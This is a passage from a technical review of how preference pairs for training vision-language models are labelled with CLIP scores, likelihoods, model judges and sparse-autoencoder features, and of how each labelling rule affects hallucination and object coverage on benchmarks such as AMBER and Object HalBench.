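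These bounds assume that the developer fixed the cut-off before looking at the sample. Trying many cut-offs and picking the best result makes the bound too optimistic, since some cut-offs will look good by luck. Suppose people label 500 random pairs, and the developer sorts them from the widest CLIP gap to the narrowest:

| Pairs retained | Wrong labels | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
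| Widest 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.7% |
| Widest 200 | 8 | 4% | 7.1% |
| All 500 | 60 | 12% | 14.7% |

With an error limit of 5%, the developer could keep 200 pairs based on the observed rates, but only 100 based on the upper bounds. The developer would therefore use the gap of the hundredth pair as the cut-off and keep about 20% of the full dataset. The other 400 human labels still help to show where the error rate rises.

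Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025) apply a similar calibration to CLIPScore in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*. Their method hides random words from the text encoder and treats a word as suspicious if the score rises without it. They choose a tolerance for the false discovery rate, normally defined as the share of flags that are wrong, and use labelled examples to find a matching cut-off.

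With a tolerance of 20%, the rate was 20.2% on new FOIL captions and 18.6% on a similar test with less familiar objects, so the cut-off transferred quite well between these two tests, which both replace a single object. The method missed more errors when the tolerance was stricter. It found the wrong word in 33.7% of the false captions at 10%, 40.2% at 20% and 48.8% at 50%.

Gomes and colleagues also warn that caption length affects the cut-off. A cut-off calibrated on long captions is too strict for short ones, and one calibrated on short captions is too lenient for long ones. For preference data, the calibration sample should therefore come from the same models and prompts as the pairs to be labelled.

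Human mistakes limit this approach too. Mickus and colleagues' annotators disagreed so often that labels from any one of them could not confirm that the error rate was within a 5% limit. A majority vote of several annotators would help. So would restricting the sample to pairs on which they clearly agree, but that sample would not measure the error rate on ambiguous pairs.

### Leaving uncertain pairs to a better judge

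Some methods choose the cut-off and guarantee its error rate in one procedure. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduces such a method for language models that compare two text answers. The user sets the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and the model abstains whenever its confidence is below the cut-off $\lambda$.

To find $\lambda$, the method starts with a very strict cut-off and calculates the upper bound from the human-labelled pairs that pass. It then lowers the cut-off step by step until the bound exceeds the limit, and keeps the last cut-off that met the limit. Trying many cut-offs does not invalidate the guarantee, because the order is fixed and testing stops at the first failure. With a small sample, the first cut-off has to let enough pairs through. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, fewer than 59 pairs would fail the test even with no errors.

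Jung and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a dataset of text summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and 500 human-labelled pairs for calibration. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random splits:

| How the cut-off was chosen | Share of pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no cut-off | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, trusting its stated probability | 89.6% | 42.0% |
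| GPT-4, observed error rate below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade of three models, upper bound below 10% | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third row shows the usual way to tune a cut-off on a labelled sample, which missed the target more than half the time. Using the upper bound instead only slightly reduced the share of pairs judged, although the models in the last two rows also differ. The 90.8% is close to the method's guarantee, since Jung and colleagues allowed it to fail in 10% of runs.

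A judge's own probabilities are a poor guide for setting the cut-off. On another dataset, AlpacaEval, GPT-4's confidence differed from its actual agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points, mostly because it was overconfident. Jung and colleagues reduced the difference to 9.5 points by prompting the model with example judgements from different annotators and averaging the resulting probabilities. The guarantee doesn't require accurate probabilities, but a better measure of confidence lets the judge keep more pairs.

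The cascade sends each pair to the small model Mistral-7B first, then to GPT-3.5 if Mistral's confidence is too low, and finally to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. If GPT-4's confidence is too low as well, the pair gets no label. Human annotators also tended to agree less on the unlabelled pairs. On ChatArena, a set of chatbot conversations, an average of 82% of annotators agreed with the majority label on these pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs that the cascade labelled.

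The mathematical guarantee holds only if the calibration pairs resemble the new ones. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another, the method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though it judged slightly fewer pairs. This is encouraging for labelling answers from a new model, but moving from short captions to long descriptions could be a bigger change.

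The same procedure could use the absolute CLIP gap as its measure of confidence. CLIP would label the pairs with wide gaps, using very little compute, and a strong vision-language model would label the rest. People could label the pairs on which both models had low confidence. Each step would need a cut-off calibrated on human labels.

When people label the uncertain items, the guarantee can instead cover the whole dataset. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) limits the share of wrong labels across all items, including those labelled by experts. Suppose CLIP labels 60% of the pairs and experts label the other 40% without errors. A 5% limit for the whole dataset then allows up to 8.3% of CLIP's labels to be wrong. *HyPAC* (2026) extends this method by searching for two cut-offs at once to minimise the total cost of labelling within the error limit.

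### Whether confident pairs are useful for training

Training on a correctly labelled pair may still change the model little. If the rejected answer describes a completely different scene, the model may already assign it a very low probability. Qiu and colleagues tested this by dividing BPO into quarters by score gap and training LLaVA-1.5-7B on each quarter with ordinary DPO.

The table shows CHAIR scores per response and per object mention on Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions. It also shows AMBER's HalRate and object coverage. All figures are percentages.

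| Training data | CHAIR, responses | CHAIR, mentions | HalRate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 54.7 | 15.9 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| CLIP gap, smallest quarter | 41.3 | 10.8 | 37.6 | 62.0 |
| CLIP gap, second quarter | 43.0 | 9.7 | 37.5 | 62.7 |
| CLIP gap, third quarter | 51.0 | 10.8 | 37.9 | 61.1 |
| CLIP gap, largest quarter | 52.7 | 12.9 | 38.9 | 55.0 |
| Likelihood gap, smallest quarter | 46.7 | 11.8 | 35.4 | 59.1 |
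| Likelihood gap, second quarter | 42.3 | 9.0 | 32.3 | 53.9 |
| Likelihood gap, third quarter | 48.3 | 11.4 | 30.5 | 55.5 |
| Likelihood gap, largest quarter | 46.3 | 10.8 | 32.4 | 54.3 |

Training on the quarter of preference pairs with the smallest CLIP gaps lowered response-level CHAIR by 13.4 percentage points, while training on the quarter with the largest gaps lowered it by 2. Object HalBench has 300 images, so each response-level figure has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference between these two quarters is therefore probably real, but the difference between the two quarters with the smallest gaps is not meaningful. When the pairs are divided by likelihood gap instead, the quarters show no clear trend.

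Results were less favourable on AMBER, where training on any of the four CLIP quarters increased coverage but did not lower HalRate. The quarter with the largest gaps did worst on both measures, and a high-confidence CLIP rule would keep many of its pairs.

Qiu and colleagues use a signed gap, which is negative whenever CLIP scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one, as it did for about 22.7% of BPO's pairs. If the pairs are split into quarters by this signed gap, roughly nine in ten pairs in the smallest-gap quarter have a negative gap. The exact share is uncertain because the 22.7% comes from a different CLIP model than the one in the main training runs.

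Likelihood matched 64.2% of the labels, so the pairs it did not match would fill the smallest quarter and about 43% of the second. The scorer may have scored the rejected answer much higher in these pairs, so they are not close calls in the ordinary sense.

Qiu and colleagues suspect that the smallest quarter contains wrong labels. Some may be wrong, but if most were, training on these pairs should have increased hallucination. The large drop in CHAIR suggests that BPO's labels were usually right and CLIP was usually wrong. If so, swapping the labels or discarding the pairs would have damaged some of the best training data.

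This is consistent with Deng and colleagues' success with swapping. BPO's original labels are fairly reliable because the rejected answers were deliberately made worse. In Deng and colleagues' pairs, both descriptions can contain hallucinations, and chance partly determines which has more.

The quarters also differ in content. Visual questions probably make up about 72% of the pairs where CLIP's scores contradict the preference label, compared with about 40% of BPO overall. The quarter with the largest gaps may contain mostly captions in which the rejected answer gets the main subject wrong. LLaVA rarely makes such errors with an undamaged image, so correcting them would help little. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the question type.

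Deng and colleagues avoided negative gaps in their own training runs by swapping the disputed labels first. They then sorted the pairs by gap, divided them into ten groups of 10,000 and trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on each group. They judged that moderate gaps worked best, but the evidence is limited. The main test used 150 images scored by GPT-4o, and in one of the three settings the results varied without a clear pattern.

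Removing the easiest pairs is a more direct test of whether training needs them. Qiu and colleagues removed 10%, 25% and 50% of BPO's easy pairs, as ranked by their difficulty measure, and trained on the rest with ordinary DPO. SeedBench, a multiple-choice test, measures general image understanding:

| Easy pairs removed | CHAIR, responses | CHAIR, mentions | SeedBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
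| None | 43.3 | 10.0 | 57.7 |
| 10% | 39.0 | 9.3 | 50.3 |
| 25% | 38.3 | 9.0 | 51.1 |
| 50% | 42.7 | 10.2 | 52.2 |

The model hallucinated about as often when it trained on half the pairs as when it trained on all of them. The lower CHAIR values at 10% and 25% could be due to chance, but the drop in general accuracy is a real drawback. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to the loss of variety in the training data. Keeping every pair and using DA-DPO's weights instead raised SeedBench accuracy to 64.8%. Weighting works only when the labels are already reliable, so a developer who creates them with CLIP still needs a cut-off to limit the errors.

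## What happens to models trained on these labels

If a score labels pairs well, a model trained on its labels should hallucinate less. But training tests the labels only indirectly, because the result also depends on who wrote the answers, how long they are, how many pairs there are and which loss the developers use. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), plain DPO lowered a LLaVA model's HalRate on AMBER from 35.9% to 25.2%. Two versions trained on pairs that a model judge had checked and sometimes repaired reached 25.5% and 26.9%. Those runs also changed the loss and the number of pairs, so the small differences are weak evidence about the labels.

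Even training on human labels can make a model hallucinate more. Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with plain DPO on 10,000 human-labelled pairs from LLaVA-RLHF and, separately, on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, which GPT-4V had rated. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with a hallucination rose from 54.7% to 58.3% after training on the human-labelled pairs and fell to 49.0% after training on the GPT-4V-rated pairs. People are probably not worse judges than GPT-4V. The two datasets contain different answers, which alone could explain the gap.

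### Captions labelled by CLIP

CLIP-DPO, the 2024 method of Ouali and colleagues, was an early large test of CLIP as a labeller. MobileVLM-v2 models, which are small and cheap to run, described images from their own training data in response to five different prompts. CLIP ranked the captions of each image, and the cut-offs described earlier left 750,000 pairs, mostly of captions. The researchers then ran DPO once through the data on LLaVA-1.5-7B and three sizes of MobileVLM-v2. These are the AMBER results before and after training, in per cent:

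| Model | HalRate | Coverage | F1 on yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 → 16.6 | 51.0 → 47.8 | 74.7 → 82.9 |
| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 8.9 → 10.8 | 39.6 → 38.9 | 66.5 → 74.9 |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 11.1 → 13.1 | 38.7 → 41.5 | 76.7 → 80.3 |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 10.4 → 10.1 | 38.9 → 38.0 | 74.1 → 80.5 |

LLaVA's HalRate fell by more than half, and its coverage fell by only 3.2 points. HA-DPO, an earlier method that trains on planted hallucinations, reached a HalRate of 19.7% on the same model, but the model's coverage dropped to 33.6%.

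The MobileVLM models did not hallucinate less in their descriptions, and for two of them HalRate rose. Their overall AMBER scores still improved, because the AMBER score averages F1 on yes-or-no questions with 100 minus CHAIR, and F1 rose by 3.6 to 8.4 points.

This pattern makes LLaVA's large drop harder to interpret. The untrained MobileVLM models hallucinate in about one description in ten and mention about 39% of the annotated objects, so they seem to write sparser descriptions than LLaVA. After training on pairs of their captions, LLaVA moved towards them on both measures. DPO doesn't directly reward LLaVA for writing like MobileVLM, since MobileVLM wrote both captions in each pair, but some of the style may carry over. The published ablations don't include a run on the same pairs with random labels, which would show how much of the drop came from CLIP's labels.

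The experiments that changed the labeller are better evidence that the labels matter. The untuned 1.7B model scores 81.4 on AMBER. Training raised the score to 85.3 with labels from the main CLIP model, 85.0 with SigLIP and 84.3 with another large CLIP model. Training on labels from OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a weaker encoder, lowered it to 79.8. The cut-offs may also have suited that encoder less well.

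Ouali and colleagues also tried a loss that allows for label errors. For an assumed error rate $\varepsilon$, it mixes the ordinary DPO loss with the loss for swapped labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=0.3$, the AMBER score was 83.1, compared with 83.3 for plain DPO at the same $\beta$. Results on other benchmarks were mixed, so there was no clear gain over plain DPO. One reason may be that the formula assumes the same chance of error in every pair, while CLIP's mistakes are concentrated in certain kinds of answer. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.1 raised plain DPO's AMBER score to 85.3.

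CLIP's labels also made the models better at naming things. In a test on nine image classification datasets, each model described the main object in its own words, and SigLIP's text encoder matched the description to the nearest class name. LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 40.0% to 47.4%, and the largest MobileVLM model's rose from 41.6% to 54.5%. This fits with CLIP giving higher scores to answers that precisely name the most prominent thing in the picture. But LLaVA's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 59.3% on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relationships.

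### Scoring sentences as the model writes them

CLIP-DPO used other models' captions to train LLaVA. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5 write both answers in each preference pair itself. The model proposes several candidates for the next sentence, and a score ranks them. The search continues from the best and the worst candidates until the answers are complete. The answer with the highest total score becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one.

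The score of a sentence $s$ is a weighted sum of CLIP similarity and likelihood:

$$R(s)=\lambda\cdot\max\big(100\cos(v,t_s),\,0\big)+(1-\lambda)\prod_{i}P(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})$$

Here $v$ and $t_s$ are CLIP's vectors for the image and the sentence, and the product is the probability of the whole sentence given the image, the prompt and the preceding text. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.9. They ran three rounds of DPO on about 13,000 images with prompts, and each round began with new answers from the latest model.

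Taken literally, this formula gives likelihood almost no influence. For the dog pair, CLIP contributes 27.9 to answer A and 26.1 to answer B, a gap of 1.8. The summed log-probabilities of −4.0 and −5.4 correspond to probabilities of 0.018 and 0.0045, which add only 0.001 to the gap. But Zhou and colleagues report average rewards of about 0.5, far below 27, so their code presumably rescales the scores.

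The total is also a sum over sentences. CLIP's part of each sentence's score is never negative, so adding a sentence, even a false one, almost always raises CLIP's part of the total. After three rounds, descriptions from the 13-billion-parameter model were 20% longer than before, while those from the 7-billion-parameter model were 6% shorter.

Both models hallucinated less after training. On 500 COCO images, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 48.8% to 26.6% after the first round, 23.0% after the second and 21.0% after the third. For the 13B model, it fell from 48.3% to 28.0% over the three rounds. Two further rounds lowered the 7B model's rate to 18.3% but did not improve the 13B model's.

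Much of this reduction may not require CLIP. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues had LLaVA sample two answers and say which was better, then trained it on those judgments. This brought the 7B model down to 24.0% and the 13B model to 37.0%. CLIP therefore appears to contribute 3 points for the 7B model and 9 for the 13B model, though some of that could come from the sentence-by-sentence search, which the comparison did not use.

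Giving CLIP more weight did help. The 7B model's rate was 40.8% at $\lambda=0.1$, 28.2% at 0.5 and 21.0% at 0.9. The results for each score alone are harder to explain. Averaged over 12 measures of hallucination and general ability, with higher values better, they were:

| Score used | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| Likelihood only | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| CLIP only | 67.5 | 69.2 |
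| Both, $\lambda=0.9$ | 72.4 | 72.0 |

Moving most of the weight from likelihood to CLIP raises the 7B model's average score, but moving the last tenth lowers it by almost five points. Keeping a little weight on likelihood may stop the search from picking odd sentences that happen to match the picture. Zhou and colleagues give only averages for the single-score runs, so it isn't clear whether the model hallucinated more or lost general ability.

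Their hallucination results also lack a measure of object coverage. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) provides one for four published models it re-tested: this one, CHAIR-DPO, HA-DPO and RLAIF-V, which was trained on feedback from open models. All four hallucinated less than the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they also named fewer objects and covered less of the image. Their captions stayed long, so a developer who checked only length would have missed the drop in coverage.

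### Using the scores as weights

DA-DPO keeps a dataset's existing labels and multiplies DPO's $\beta$ by a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the CLIP and likelihood gaps. With Qiu and colleagues' base $\beta$ of 0.2, the effective $\beta$ is close to 0.4 for pairs with wide gaps and close to 0.2 for pairs with small or negative gaps.

A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point because each pair's gradient shrinks sooner. At an effective $\beta$ of 0.4, the gradient factor for a pair falls from 0.5 to 0.12 once training has multiplied the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's by about 150. At 0.2, the same drop requires multiplying that ratio by about 22,000.

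LLaVA-1.5-7B had a HalRate of 35.7% after plain DPO on BPO. The rate was 31.9% with weights from CLIP, 29.9% with weights from likelihood and 28.0% with both. But the plain DPO result comes from BPO's published model, which used a $\beta$ of 0.1. DA-DPO's effective $\beta$ is two to four times as high, so the weighted models differ from the plain DPO model in the overall strength of training as well as in the weights.

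Qiu and colleagues also ran plain DPO at higher settings, which gives a fairer comparison. The table adds Object HalBench's response-level CHAIR and accuracy on two general benchmarks, SeedBench and GQA, all in per cent:

| Training | HalRate | Coverage | CHAIR, responses | SeedBench | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 51.0 | 54.7 | 66.1 | 62.0 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 35.7 | 58.4 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
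| DPO, $\beta=0.2$ | 30.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 58.5 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.3$ | 29.4 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.4$ | 30.8 | 56.5 | 45.3 | 55.4 | 58.9 |
| DA-DPO, base $\beta=0.2$ | 28.0 | 57.4 | 39.7 | 64.8 | 59.8 |

Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 without any scores lowers HalRate to 30.0%, so the weights account for about two points of the reduction. AMBER has only about 1,000 images, so each rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. CLIP weights alone gave 31.9%, no better than plain DPO with the higher $\beta$.

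The evidence for the weights is stronger on general ability. DA-DPO's SeedBench accuracy is at least seven points above every plain DPO run and close to that of the untrained model. Using either score alone gave a similar result, 63.8% with CLIP and 64.3% with likelihood. However, the plain DPO results are erratic. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on SeedBench and rose by 13 on GQA between $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.2$, so it is doubtful that either benchmark measures only general understanding.

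Dividing the likelihood by the number of tokens made little difference. It gave a HalRate of 29.3% instead of 28.0%, but a slightly better CHAIR score on Object HalBench, at 37.7%.

On newer models, DA-DPO's gains came with larger losses. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's HalRate fell from 70.4% to 51.8%, but its coverage also fell, from 74.8% to 64.1%. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on 50,000 pairs, HalRate fell from 48.8% to 42.3%, but coverage dropped by more than ten points and F1 on POPE's yes-or-no questions fell from 88.6% to 80.6%.

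### Changing only the labels

The best evidence so far comes from the November 2026 study by Liang and colleagues, which varies the labelling rule while keeping the answers, loss and training settings fixed. For each VLFeedback prompt, they drew two of the available answers at random and labelled that pair with each rule. They then ran DPO with $\beta=0.1$ on each rule's labels. The batch size and number of steps imply about 10,000 pairs.

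One set of labels came from GPT-4V's ratings, another from plain CLIP similarity, and a third from CLIP similarity combined with response likelihood. Liang and colleagues call the last two CLIP-DPO and DA-DPO, but they leave out CLIP-DPO's cut-offs and turn DA-DPO's weights into labels. The comparison therefore tests labels taken directly from the raw scores, which is closer to the question here than either original paper.

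The remaining two rules use sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into separate features. One is SAE-V, an earlier method, and the other is MA-SAE, the researchers' own. The table shows AMBER's HalRate with object coverage in brackets, in per cent:

| Source of labels | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.6 (51.8) | 30.8 (51.8) | 62.4 (71.2) |
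| GPT-4V ratings | 32.7 (54.3) | 33.6 (54.8) | 63.2 (71.2) |
| CLIP | 30.4 (55.3) | 31.5 (55.5) | 63.3 (72.3) |
| CLIP and likelihood | 31.9 (53.5) | 29.8 (53.6) | 61.5 (71.1) |
| SAE-V | 39.5 (54.1) | 34.4 (53.6) | 59.1 (70.2) |
| MA-SAE | 17.2 (48.0) | 17.9 (49.6) | 57.4 (72.5) |

CLIP's labels worked about as well as GPT-4V's, even though CLIP takes very little compute to run. They gave a slightly lower HalRate on both LLaVA models, but on Object HalBench the 13B model did better with GPT-4V's labels (41.3% of its descriptions contained a hallucination, against 45.7% with CLIP's). The similar results are surprising because CLIP had matched only 59% of the VLFeedback labels in Qiu and colleagues' test. Since the two sets of labels disagree so often, some of the effect probably comes from training on these answers at all, whichever of them is marked as chosen.

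The labels still matter, since training on SAE-V's labels made the 7B model hallucinate more than it did before. A run with random labels would have been a useful baseline here, as it would have been for CLIP-DPO.

Adding likelihood to CLIP did not help overall. Compared with CLIP alone, it lowered HalRate for two of the three models but increased hallucination on Object HalBench and COCO descriptions for all three. The largest difference was on Object HalBench, where 51.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions contained a hallucination with both, compared with 42.3% with CLIP alone. This could be because likelihood performs poorly on captions, and all these benchmarks test descriptions.

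The original CLIP-DPO reached a HalRate of 16.6% on nearly the same starting model, compared with 30.4% here. It used 75 times as many pairs, strict cut-offs and captions from different models. Its coverage fell, whereas coverage rose here. CLIP chose the preferred answer in both cases, so its choices alone can't explain the original's larger drop in HalRate.

Training on GPT-4V's or CLIP's labels did not reduce HalRate for InternVL3-8B, a newer and stronger model. The answers in VLFeedback may be the problem. The dataset dates from 2023 and 2024, and some of its answers come from models much weaker than InternVL3, so the better of two random answers may still be worse than what InternVL3 would write.

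### A score from the model's own features

MA-SAE reduced hallucination far more than the other rules. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the dictionary has 20,480 features, and each image or text token activates at most 64 of them. Some features respond to recognisable things, such as zebras or double-decker buses.

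An ordinary autoencoder may use different features for a zebra in the picture and the word "zebra". Liang and colleagues divide the dictionary into image-only features, text-only features and features shared by both kinds of token. An extra loss term trains each shared feature to respond to both the image and the text of the same example. Text-only features can then represent wording habits such as "seems to", so that these habits don't affect the score.

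To score an answer, the researchers run the image and the answer through the vision-language model and take its vectors from a middle layer. If $S_V$ is the set of shared features that the image activates and $S_T$ the set that the answer activates, the score is

$$\text{Ground}=\frac{|S_V\cap S_T|}{|S_T|}$$

Suppose answer A activates 40 shared features and the image activates 34 of them, so A scores 34/40, or 0.85. Answer B adds "next to a child". If that phrase activates 10 more features and the image activates only 3 of those, B scores 37/50, or 0.74, and the label is right.

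As with F-CLIPScore, a true detail can lower the total. This happens when the image activates a smaller share of the detail's features than of the answer's other features. Unlike GPT-4V's ratings, the score barely favors hedging. Among pairs with answers of similar length, MA-SAE's preferred answers had 1.02 times as many hedging expressions as its rejected ones, compared with 1.48 times for GPT-4V's.

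Scoring each answer requires running the vision-language model, as computing likelihoods does, so it is much slower than using CLIP. A developer also has to train a separate autoencoder for each model.

### How much of the gain is length

MA-SAE's preferred answer was shorter in 76% of the VLFeedback pairs, and the median length difference within a pair was 52%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the LLaVA models learned from this to write less and mention fewer objects. They report two checks on whether length or coverage explains the whole improvement.

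In the first test, Liang and colleagues took more than 2,000 captions without hallucinated objects and replaced one object in each with an absent one, keeping length and style the same. When the replacement was random, MA-SAE using LLaVA-1.5-7B ranked the original higher in 94.3% of cases, and the model judge did so in 81.6%. When the replacement often appears in similar scenes, such as a knife for a fork, the figures were 88.4% and 79.3%. MA-SAE clearly detects more than length. But CLIP also detects this kind of error well, with 94.1% accuracy on SugarCrepe's replaced objects, and Liang and colleagues did not run it on their captions.

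The second check compared the trained models on AMBER images where both mentioned exactly the same annotated objects. On 442 such images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's HalRate was 15.8% after training on MA-SAE's labels and 31.7% after training on GPT-4V's. The gap is as large as on the full benchmark, so lower coverage can't be the main explanation. One model could still have written shorter text around the same objects, which would leave less room for false ones. The check also leaves out CLIP, whose labels had raised LLaVA's coverage.

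Training on a model's own answers is another way to reduce the effect of length. Liang and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt from the model being trained and drew each pair from these. The median difference in length fell to 14%, although MA-SAE still preferred the shorter answer in 59% of pairs. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, HalRate was 23.8% with MA-SAE's labels and 28.7% with the judge's, at nearly equal coverage.

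MA-SAE's lead over the judge on AMBER thus shrank from 15.5 points to about 5, which suggests that length contributed a good deal to the earlier lead. On Object HalBench, the lead remained large, with rates of 23.0% for MA-SAE and 42.3% for the judge. InternVL3-8B improved much more when trained on its own answers than on VLFeedback's. MA-SAE's labels lowered its HalRate from 62.4% to 45.4%, and coverage stayed at about 71%.

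Separating the features was essential. When Liang and colleagues removed the image-only and text-only parts but kept the same scoring formula, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a HalRate of 28.6% and an Object HalBench rate of 42.3%, almost identical to the judge's results.

### When the loss matters more than the labels

Liang and colleagues also trained on the VLFeedback pairs with *mDPO*, which adds two terms to the DPO loss. One rewards the model for finding the chosen answer more probable with the real image than with a small crop of it. The other discourages the chosen answer from becoming less probable than it was at the start. These are the HalRates for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

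| Source of labels | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V ratings | 32.7 | 23.7 |
| CLIP | 30.4 | 25.6 |
| CLIP and likelihood | 31.9 | 27.2 |
| SAE-V | 39.5 | 24.9 |
| MA-SAE | 17.2 | 19.4 |

Except with MA-SAE's labels, changing the loss lowered HalRate by 5 to 15 points, more than replacing GPT-4V's labels with CLIP's did. It also made the results of the first four rules much more similar and removed CLIP's small lead over GPT-4V. The added terms depend less on which answer was preferred, because most answers in VLFeedback fit the full image better than a crop covering at most a fifth of it. With this loss, a poor labeller can therefore look nearly as good as a better one.

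InternVL3-8B again changed little. After training with mDPO, its HalRate was 60.7% with CLIP's labels, 63.4% with GPT-4V's and 57.1% with MA-SAE's, compared with 62.4% before training. Training on its own answers had made a much bigger difference, but Liang and colleagues tried those answers only with MA-SAE and the model judge, not with CLIP or likelihoods. A developer who wanted to use CLIP or likelihoods to relabel a model's new answers after every round would need that result.
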